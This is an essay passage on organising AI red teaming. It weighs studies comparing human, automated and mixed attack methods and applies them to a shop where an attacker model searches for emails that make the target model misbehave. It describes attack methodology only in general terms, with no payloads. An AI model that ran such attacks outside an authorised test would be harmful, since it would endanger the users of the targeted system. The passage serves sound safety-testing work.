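Many researchers recommend combining people and models. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because red teamers still have no standard definition of success. It also recommends automation that helps testers develop their skills and adapt to new threats. Tasks should therefore be chosen for automation with care, because if models do all the routine attacks, new testers may never get the practice they need to find unusual ones.

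Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should find promising lines of attack and leave software to explore the variations. Mixed cases in their study had a lower success rate than purely automated ones, but a case counted as mixed when one user had both manual and automated sessions on the same puzzle. Many of these users probably switched methods because the first had failed, which would make the mixed cases harder on average. The study did not assign people to methods at random, so it can't show which approach works best.

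Other evidence gives some support to this division of labour. AutoRedTeamer, which searches research papers for new techniques, owed much of its success to combining attacks that people had designed. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red follows guidance well when testers give it examples or a general strategy. A person with a new idea can therefore use such a model to try it in hundreds of forms within hours. Neither result shows that a mixed team beats people alone or a model alone on the same budget. A fair trial would give all three the same budget, let each choose its own goals, and count the distinct faults that independent experts considered worth fixing.

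Until someone runs that trial, the shop has good reason to divide the work between people and an attacker model. The fraud investigator and a few customers can choose the goals, including some that are not on any public list. An attacker model from a company other than the target's developer can then search for emails that achieve them. People should read a sample of the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, because a reply that the judge marks as safe may still be insulting or wrong.

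A mixed team can also become a formality. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people but do little to protect them. All six exercises it examined found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The paper suggests that teams of insiders and outsiders could help if the organisation also had to disclose their recommendations and its response. At the shop, this would mean giving someone outside the project the authority to delay the launch, and recording the reason if the shop overruled the team.
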